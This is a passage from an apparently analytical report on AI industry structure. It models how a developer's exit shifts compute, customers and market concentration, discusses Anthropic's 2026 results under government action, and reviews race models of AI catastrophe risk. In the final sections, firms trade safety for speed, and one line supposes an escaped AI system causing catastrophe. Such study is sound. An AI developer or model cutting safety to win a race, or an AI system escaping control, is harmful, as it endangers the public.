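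If the chips return to an open market, every surviving firm that rents chips can benefit. Suppose the five firms rent all the available chips, each spends a fixed budget, and C's budget is 15% of the total. When C leaves, the price falls by 15% and each survivor gets 18% more compute. If the five firms account for only half of all spending on AI chips, the price falls by 7.5% instead.

This effect may be hard to see while demand is growing fast. Anthropic's chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. A firm that short of compute could take over a rival's chips without the market price falling. The supplier may also prefer one large customer to an open sale, as SpaceX did when it leased more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic.

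A count of the chips may overstate their usefulness to the new user. Colossus 1 contains several kinds of Nvidia chip, and Tom's Hardware reports that this mixture made it unsuitable for training SpaceX's own model. Anthropic planned to use it mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Such capacity helps a surviving firm keep its customers, but it helps with training only if it frees better chips elsewhere. A modeller could therefore treat training compute and compute for serving customers as separate assets.

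### Customers

Economists use diversion ratios to describe where customers go. The diversion ratio from C to A is the fraction of C's lost customers that A gains. In the proportional case above, it is 40/85, or 47%. If A is a poor substitute for C, the ratio could be much lower even though A is the largest firm.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and finds that switching between AI models was far from proportional. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous Sonnet model fell, while use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models showed no clear change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users quickly without a visible drop in the use of comparable models. These were product launches, not exits, and when a brand disappears its customers can't stay with it. But the results suggest that a modeller should look for C's closest substitute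 before assuming that C's customers will go to the largest firm.

Many customers already use a substitute. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants and 53% at least three. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, so the shares among all users are probably lower. Someone who already uses two assistants can use the second more when the first disappears. Data on which products people use together would therefore help a modeller estimate diversion ratios.

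In June 2026, a US export-control order created a rough test of where a departing firm's customers go. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*) and restored access to Fable 5 in early July. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each developer's share of OpenRouter traffic in the weeks around the withdrawal. The table compares the actual changes in share with those expected if the other developers had gained Anthropic's lost share in proportion to their size.

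| Developer | Share, 9–15 June (%) | Share, 23–29 June (%) | Actual change (points) | Proportional change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7 | 17.6 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 6.7 | +6.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5 | 22.1 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| Google | 8.7 | 7.3 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 | +0.1 |

The proportional rule predicts these changes badly, but the withdrawal was probably not the main cause of Z.ai's gain. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, traffic to Z.ai's GLM models was still below its earlier level. It rose fivefold the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Anthropic's other models also remained available, so many of its customers could stay. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly a cheap new model can win users than of where customers go when a developer closes.

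Businesses had other reasons to switch. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending by moving much of its AI use to GLM and Moonshot's Kimi and taking other measures, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. KrASIA also reports that the threat of sudden government action led more companies to adopt Chinese models. If a shock makes customers distrust a whole group of suppliers, a leader in that group may gain little from a rival's exit.

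Switching can be harder outside OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot users can't easily take their conversation history and personal settings to another provider. A departing firm can make it easier to move to any competitor by letting users export their data. Inflection said it would do this five months after the Microsoft deal, when it also announced a limit on free use of Pi.

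Customers may also avoid the firm that takes over their supplier. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Google and OpenAI ended their contracts with Scale AI, which prepares training data, after its 2025 deal with Meta because they feared that Meta would learn about their work. An AI developer could likewise lose business customers if one of their competitors bought it. In a model of such a sale, the staff and technology would go to the buyer and the customers to its rivals.

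### How one exit can cause another

A survivor that gains a departing firm's staff and compute can lower its costs, which makes the race harder for the others and may push out the next firm. The lottery contest gives a way to calculate how large this effect must be to force another exit. With unit costs of 1, 1.25, 1.42, 1.47 and 1.53, firms A to E have the same revenue shares in the contest as in the example. If C loses its funding and leaves, and no survivor gets its staff or chips, then by the earlier formula A's share rises by 2.9 percentage points, B's by 3.6, D's by 4.2 and E's by 4.4.

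The HHI is then 3,068, compared with 3,367 in the proportional case. A modeller who uses a lottery contest therefore implicitly assumes a transfer rule for customers that favours the smaller firms.

If C's staff and chips lower A's unit cost by 25%, A's share rises to 55% and the other firms' shares return to 25%, 12% and 8%, so A has in effect taken all of C's customers. The other survivors end up better off than before C left if the cost reduction is smaller, and worse off if it is larger.

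Suppose the yearly prize is the industry's $100 billion of revenue, and each firm must pay a fixed $0.6 billion a year to take part. While C is still in the race, E earns $0.64 billion before this fixed cost, so it barely covers it. If C's resources go to A, A's staff and compute grow by 37.5%. The table shows how this affects costs under two assumptions. Under constant returns, a firm halves its unit cost by doubling its staff and compute, and under diminishing returns by quadrupling them.

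| Who gets C's staff and chips | Change in that firm's unit cost | Shares of A, B, D and E (%, rounded) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survivor | None | 43, 29, 16, 12 | 3,068 |
| A, with diminishing returns | −15% | 50, 27, 14, 10 | 3,476 |
| A, with constant returns | −27% | 58, 27, 15, 0 | 4,308 |
| E, with diminishing returns | −41% | 37, 21, 0, 43 | 3,590 |

With constant returns, E can no longer cover its fixed cost and leaves. The process then stops, because E's exit also gives D more customers. A's unit cost would have to fall by more than another third to push D out. With diminishing returns, E stays and earns $0.97 billion before paying its fixed cost, which is more than it earned before C left.

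If E gets C's resources instead, E overtakes A, and D leaves. One exit can therefore lead to another even when the leader gains nothing. The last row depends heavily on the assumption that E could use a team and a stock of chips almost twice the size of its own.

Limits to team size are one reason returns to hiring might diminish. The investment firm Heavybit notes that Meta had a clear lead in open models at the start of 2025 and spent billions of dollars on hiring, but lost that lead to Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese models. This case suggests that a modeller shouldn't assume constant returns without evidence, though it can't show that hiring doesn't help, since Meta might have done even worse without it.

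Electricity is another limit. Chips are of little use without a building and power, and Colossus 1 was valuable to Anthropic partly because it came with more than 300 megawatts. A survivor that gains a rival's customers but not its data centres may have to ration its service. Anthropic's usage limits had frustrated customers before the SpaceX deal. Customers who hit such limits can switch to another developer, which spreads the gains from an exit across more firms.

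Contracts can also make a gain temporary or let others share it. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk has reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Because Microsoft's licence from Inflection was not exclusive, Inflection could still license the same technology to others.

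Copying can cancel the leader's advantage. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to KrASIA. In a lottery contest, only the ratios between firms' costs affect their shares. If copying lowered every survivor's unit cost by the same 27% as A's, E would stay in and the HHI would return to 3,068, although total effort would be higher. Cheaper compute would have the same effect if it reduced every survivor's costs in the same proportion.

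## Testing which firms a shock drives out

A shock, such as a fall in demand or a refusal by investors to put in more money, often drives out the first firm, and its exit can lead to others. Which firms are most exposed depends on the kind of shock and on what each firm has already promised to pay. Medium-sized developers may be the most likely to leave, because they pay for frontier development without the income of the largest firms.

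### Costs that stay the same when sales fall

The argument starts from fixed costs, which hardly change with the number of customers. Training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that could soon approach $1 billion.

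A developer with many customers can spread this cost across them, an economy of scale. A technology group can also use one model in its search engine, office software and cloud service, an economy of scope. Korinek and Vipra identify both in AI development and expect them to push the market towards concentration. A specialist avoids most of the cost by training smaller models behind the frontier for customers who don't need the best. A medium-sized developer pays the full cost but has fewer customers and products to spread it over.

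The argument also requires prices to exceed the cost of serving customers, so that some revenue is left for fixed costs. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until nothing is left for fixed costs. In that situation, even a large independent developer would need outside money. Prices have since left more room for at least one firm. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

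In a model without fixed costs, a fall in demand drives no firm out. In the basic lottery contest, for example, if the prize shrinks by 30%, every firm cuts its effort by 30%, earns 30% less and stays in the race.

### A 30% fall in demand

Suppose that firms A to D in the five-firm industry each have a fixed cost of $11 billion a year and that E, a specialist, has a fixed cost of $3 billion. For simplicity, assume that they have no other costs and that a fall in demand reduces every firm's revenue by the same percentage. A firm with initial revenue R and fixed cost F breaks even when demand has fallen by 1 − F/R.

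| Firm | Yearly revenue ($ billion) | Fixed cost ($ billion) | Largest fall in demand it can bear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 11 | 72.5 |
| B | 25 | 11 | 56 |
| C | 15 | 11 | 26.7 |
| D | 12 | 11 | 8.3 |
| E | 8 | 3 | 62.5 |

The smallest firm, E, is safer than three of its four rivals, and the weakest firms are mid-sized. D would still be the weakest even if E's spending rose to $7.3 billion a year. But if E's customers began to insist on frontier models and E had to spend $11 billion too, it would lose money before any shock.

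Now suppose demand falls by 30%. The table shows each firm's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, if the customers of any firm that leaves split among the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' sizes.

| Firm | All five stay | D leaves | C leaves | C and D leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| B | 6.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| D | −2.6 | – | −1.1 | – |
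| E | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

C and D both lose money, but only C can gain from a war of attrition. If D leaves, C's revenue recovers to $11.9 billion and C makes a small profit. If C leaves first, D still loses money. If both firms expect the fall to last, D therefore leaves at once and C stays, which raises the HHI from 2,658 to 3,246. In Ghemawat and Nalebuff's theory of declining industries, the larger firm leaves first, but their firms have equal unit costs, while here the smaller firm has higher unit costs.

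With a larger fall, D's customers are no longer enough to save C. After D leaves, C has 15/88 of the remaining revenue, so it breaks even when

(1 − f) · 100 · 15/88 = 11, which gives f ≈ 35.5%

where f is the fall in demand. Beyond this point both firms leave, and the HHI reaches 4,295. A slightly deeper slump can therefore add over 1,000 points to the index, and a modeller should try a range of shocks instead of reporting one.

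C's recovery also depends on where D's customers go. After the 30% fall, C needs about $0.5 billion, or 6%, of D's $8.4 billion in revenue to break even. A proportional split gives C 17%. If nearly all of D's customers went to A, C would fail too.

A temporary fall is easier to survive. D earned $1 billion a year before the shock and loses $2.6 billion a year during it. At an interest rate of 10%, its expected profits afterwards justify three years of losses, but not four. D would need $7.8 billion to cover those three years. If it had less and no investor would lend it the rest, it would have to leave a business that was still worth keeping.

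### Contracts, backers and distinct products

The claim that medium-sized developers are the most exposed to a shock is partly true by definition, because firms with very large revenue or a rich parent company aren't counted as medium-sized. A modeller can test this claim by ranking firms on revenue alone and checking whether those in the middle fail more often.

A large firm's own contracts can make it vulnerable to a shock. Suppose A's commitments to chips and data centres bring its fixed cost to $35 billion. It can then bear a fall of only 12.5%, less than half of what C can bear. After the 30% fall, it loses $7 billion a year, more than any other firm. Leaving would save A little if it had to pay for the contracts anyway, so the danger is that it runs out of cash rather than chooses to quit.

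If A failed and its customers spread proportionally across the four remaining firms, all four would be profitable, and D would earn $3 billion a year. The HHI would be 2,939, lower than after D's exit. A's weakness therefore gives D a reason to accept losses of $2.6 billion a year while it waits, if D thinks A will run out of money soon. But if A couldn't pay its debts and its creditors agreed to accept less, A would stay in the race with lower costs, and D would have gained nothing by waiting.

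A backer can also reverse the order of exit, so having a willing backer may matter more than current size. Suppose D belongs to a technology group that is willing to cover its losses. D stays, and C would keep losing $0.5 billion a year with no prospect of D leaving. C therefore exits, although it is larger and was closer to breaking even. The HHI is then 3,367, which is higher than if D, the weakest firm, had been allowed to fail. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited xAI as evidence that anyone prepared to spend enough could compete, since it had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

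The backer can be a state. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a collapse in AI investment would hurt Chinese developers less than American ones, because the Chinese developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital and have concentrated on smaller, cheaper models. This is an expert's scenario and doesn't estimate how much support any firm would get. It also assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which developments in 2026 did not support. A modeller can still use the mechanism by subtracting the expected subsidy from a firm's fixed cost.

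Finally, a shock rarely reduces every firm's sales by the same fraction. If C's product resembles everyone else's and D's does something customers can't get elsewhere, C might lose 30% of its revenue and D only 5%. D would then make $0.4 billion and C would lose $0.5 billion.

### How the kind of shock changes the result

A funding shock drives out firms that need outside money. In the example, every firm was profitable at the start, so investors could not force any of them out. Suppose instead that staying at the frontier costs $22 billion a year because all the leading firms are building data centres. A and B can pay this out of revenue, but C needs $7 billion a year from investors and D needs $10 billion. If investors stop funding them, C and D leave even though they have lost no customers. E still spends $3 billion and is hardly affected.

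Real funding shocks may threaten firms further up the ranking. Axios reported that some analysts suspected even OpenAI, then the best-known independent laboratory, could run short of cash, because it might have to borrow while Google, Meta and Microsoft paid for AI with profits from their other businesses. A modeller should therefore treat independence and size as separate properties of a firm.

Cheap open-weight models cause a different kind of shock by pushing down prices. A firm that loses customers saves the cost of serving them, but a firm that cuts its prices has no such saving. Suppose A spends 40% of its revenue on serving customers and has its original fixed cost of $11 billion. It could survive losing 54% of its customers but a price cut of only 32.5%, if the lower price attracted no new business.

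Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, argues that cheap models most threaten firms whose products are neither clearly the best nor clearly the cheapest. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs about a twelfth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by Minevich's comparison, and scores about as well on benchmarks. Anthropic handled about 12% of the text on OpenRouter but received roughly half of the money spent there, which suggests that some customers will pay much more for a model they think is better.

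This claim is about the middle in quality, which may not be the middle in size, since a small laboratory could have the best coding model and a very large company a mediocre one. Minevich is an investor giving an opinion, and OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, so the pressure on other sellers may be weaker. Still, it seems to reach premium sellers. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason.

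A shortage of chips or memory raises fixed costs. In the example, D can bear a rise of 9%, C 36%, B 127%, E 167% and A 264%. The order is the same as for a fall in demand, because both depend on the ratio of fixed cost to revenue. In practice, the timing of a firm's contracts can matter more than its size. A firm that has already agreed a price for several years is protected, while one that needs extra capacity quickly has to pay the market price, however high.

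Anthropic was in the second position in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that compute under short-term commitments cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A premium of only 13% would have added as much to costs as the whole operating loss. But a firm can stop renting short-term compute in a slump. A developer that replaces it with cheaper long-term contracts lowers its costs in good years and becomes more like the version of A with $35 billion of commitments.

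Government action often falls on one firm, and its effect on concentration depends on which firm that is. If an order costs A 30% of its revenue and the lost customers go to the other four firms in proportion to each firm's size, A is still profitable, D's profit rises from $1 billion to $3.4 billion, and the HHI falls to about 2,310. The same order against C would leave C with a loss.

### Anthropic in 2026

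The US government acted against Anthropic several times in 2026, so the company's accounts offer a partial test. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the prospectus described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

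The designation had more than one legal basis, and courts ruled differently on them. In August, a federal judge in California called one version unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

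The export-control order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

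The table lists these events alongside Anthropic's results. Rijo gives figures for the second and third quarters and for the first half of the year. The first-quarter figures are derived from the first-half and second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −1.7 | Ban on federal use and Pentagon designation |
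| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 | Export-control order, 12 to 30 June |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 | Court rulings for and against the designation |

Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though nearly all of the withdrawal fell in that quarter. The direct loss was probably small. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the company had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had tightly restricted access to Mythos 5, so neither had had much chance to earn money. The Pentagon contract at stake, signed in 2025, was worth $200 million, little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The full cost of the designation and the federal ban could be higher because they also affect contractors and other agencies. The prospectus warned of material losses.

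If customers left for good after the June order, the loss would show up in the third quarter, when growth slowed to 47%. The price reductions explain little of the slowdown, since growth would have been about 52% without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other explanations: some users disliked several of Anthropic's models, rules on keeping customers' data made Fable harder to sell, and OpenAI had released a strong competitor. Growth of 144% would also have been hard to repeat. The accounts don't show how many customers left because they feared another order, so they can't be used to separate this effect from the others.

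The operating loss is even weaker evidence about government action. The company attributed the loss mainly to the expensive short-term compute and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit.

Investors also kept backing the company. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November its stock-market listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), with all but about $2 billion going to the company rather than existing shareholders. The government's actions therefore did not cause a funding shock, though they might have for a developer whose investors already had doubts.

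Anthropic is hard to call medium-sized by then. It had more revenue than OpenAI, and Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. The term would have fitted better a year before, when its quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion. It may still apply because Anthropic has no large outside business to support it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that the lead could be brief, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. An established technology group could thus raise about as much as the largest share sale in history and also draw on its other profits.

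Anthropic's commitments make it look more like the overcommitted version of A than like C or D. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion, while revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year. The comparison is rough because some of the money may pay for equipment that lasts for years, but Anthropic appears to need either growth or its cash reserves to meet its commitments. With the money from the listing, those reserves could cover $70 billion a year for about three years without any revenue, if the company had no other costs. A lasting fall in demand would therefore test Anthropic far more severely than the government did.

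The events of 2026 show that a fast-growing developer with plenty of cash can survive government action against it, but they provide little evidence about whether a weaker firm could. They also suggest that governments may target the strongest developers first, since the June order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models. The threat can also spread to firms that the order does not name. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars in the same way, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

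Even D, the weakest firm in the example, could survive an order as short as the one in June, which lasted 18 days. If the government stopped all of D's sales for 30 days, D would still break even for the year, and C could bear 97 days, as long as their customers came back. But if 10% of D's customers never returned, D would lose money every year from then on.

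## Working out what fewer rivals do to speed and safety

A modeller who knows which firm leaves and who takes over its assets can then work out how the survivors behave. Three models of AI development mostly support the idea that fewer rivals make a race slower and safer, but for different reasons, none of which applies to every exit.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The oldest of the three is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity and runs from 0 to 1. When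 e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can finish first only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

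s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind. If its lead is Δ, that level is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

For example, suppose three firms have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with an enmity of 0.8. The lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of a disaster is 75%. If the runner-up leaves and nobody gets its resources, the lead grows to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.625 and the chance of a disaster falls to 37.5%. The leader's score falls from 0.65 to 0.275, so the AI arrives later. If the third firm leaves instead, nothing changes because the lead is still 0.2.

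The same pattern holds on average. Suppose enmity is 1 and each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With n firms, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), so the average chance of a disaster is n/(n + 1). Going from five firms to four lowers that chance only from 83% to 80%, because most exits don't change the average risk. If the runner-up leaves, the average lead doubles and the risk falls to 67%. If the leader leaves, the new leader has the same average lead as the old one, so the risk stays at 83%. If any of the other three leaves, the lead doesn't change.

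Shocks often drive out medium-sized or weaker AI firms. In this model, their exits make the race safer only if the transfer of their staff and chips widens the gap between the two strongest firms.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of firms. Going from three firms to two lowers the average risk from 75% to 67%, and so does keeping all three and cutting enmity from 1 to 0.75. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that firms could reduce enmity by promising to donate part of any enormous profit. If every firm valued the donations as highly as its own profit, pledging a quarter of the prize would be enough to cut enmity from 1 to 0.75.

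The effect of extra firms can also reverse when each firm knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues show that only weak firms then cut safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk rises from 56% with two firms to 72% with five. If capabilities range up to 5, full safety slows most firms only slightly, and the risk falls from 3.0% with two firms to 1.3% with five because the best of five firms is rarely weak enough to take chances.

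### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, firms give up speed directly when they choose more safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has firms divide scarce resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms divide the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

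Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Dziuda gives this explanation, which also underlies Tan's suicide region, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work.

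A made-up example shows how having more firms can put an industry in that region. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 40% with three firms and 60% with six, the expected value of building AGI is 60 − 40 = 20 with three firms and 40 − 60 = −20 with six. But with six firms, a firm that lets a rival build equally risky AGI expects −60, so it still prefers to race.

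Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number.

These results imply that the effect of a firm's exit depends on where its resources go. If the survivors share them, the total stays the same and the risk falls. If the resources leave the race too, for instance because a technology group uses the chips for its search engine, each survivor has less than it would have had with a share of them. That lowers the risk further when many firms remain, but raises it when few do, which could cancel the benefit of having one fewer rival.

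### Sharing the hazard

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each month of delay removes some hazard. Gan calculates how much it must remove before a laboratory will accept it. With N identical laboratories, this hurdle is

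Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If all the laboratories slowed down together, the hurdle would be only r, because one of them would still win the prize. A laboratory that slows down alone also loses part of its chance of winning. And because it contributes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, its delay removes only 1/N as much hazard as a joint delay would. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality.

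With three laboratories, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Of that, about 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 0.25 from discounting. The table shows the results for different numbers of laboratories. The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Laboratories | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research (%) | Length of the period (months) | Chance of a catastrophe (%) |
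|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Five | 12.5 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

Going from five laboratories to four changes nothing, because the laboratories spend all they can on research in both cases. Going from three to two adds ten months to development and lowers the risk by 22 points.

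Part of that improvement comes from assuming that the industry's hazard at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so each survivor becomes responsible for a larger share of it when one leaves. Gan also considers a fixed hazard for each laboratory. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. When one of three laboratories leaves, the risk still falls to about 56%, but mostly because there is one fewer source of danger. The other two still put about 35% of their compute into research and finish in about 20 months.

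A laboratory that stays in the race but slows down has a similar effect. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of laboratories. With Gan's values for the prize, a single rival would slow down too, two rivals would not react, and three would speed up. An exit could therefore make the remaining laboratories more willing to slow down when one of them does.

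In the ideal version of open source described earlier, laboratories would have no lead to compete for. Each laboratory's research would also advance all of them, so each would take into account all the hazard it added. The hurdle would be r regardless of the number of laboratories, and the period would last 69 months. Removing only the contest for the prize would lengthen the period to 55 months, with a 12% risk.

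These figures all describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is also an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If a head start has half the assumed effect on the odds, three laboratories take 29 months and the risk is 49%, a bigger improvement than if one of them left the race. The common rule also relies on a long delay. If it could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

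### A model in which two firms are the most dangerous

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In the model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, and the firms' strengths determine their chances of winning, as effort does in the lottery contest. A catastrophe occurs if the firm with the loosest restrictions exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

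A firm with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all firms end up equally loose. If one of them then loosens its restrictions slightly more, it faces the whole added risk of a catastrophe, however many rivals it has. But its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This factor is 0.25 with two firms and 0.16 with five, so firms with more rivals gain less from recklessness. A single firm has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk.

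The table compares the chance of a catastrophe in the three models that allow it to be calculated. Armstrong and colleagues' figures are for the average race with an enmity of 1. Polborn's figures are for a lottery contest with a prize worth half as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The models define risk differently, so only the changes within each column are meaningful.

| Firms | Armstrong and colleagues (%) | Gan (%) | Polborn (%) |
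|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 53 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 83 | 81 | 6.8 |

Gan and Polborn disagree largely because the firms in their models take different amounts of the danger into account. In Gan's main case, a laboratory's share of the hazard shrinks as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, the loosest firm creates the entire risk, so a firm that is looser than the others can't treat the danger as mostly someone else's. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the danger adds up across laboratories or comes from the worst one. Adding it up is probably closer to the truth if one escaped system would be enough to cause the catastrophe and any laboratory might produce it.

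Which firm leaves can matter more than how many remain. In Polborn's model, the firm that most wants to win determines how reckless all the firms are. If one of five firms values the prize twice as highly as the others do, the risk is 11.8%. The risk falls to 7.7% if that firm leaves, but rises to 13.0% if one of the others leaves instead.

Polborn's figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every firm is as reckless as possible, because no firm can reduce the risk by being careful alone. The paper's formula also accounts only for small changes in a firm's restrictions, so it can be wrong when the contest is steep. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a risk of 42% with two firms and 32% with five. But one of the five would gain by loosening its restrictions by 6%. The safest equilibrium with five firms has a risk of 38%, so two firms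 are still the worst case, but by a smaller margin.

### How people and language models behave in a race

In all these models, firms calculate their best responses. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Their analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100.

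Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would lose all their earnings. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

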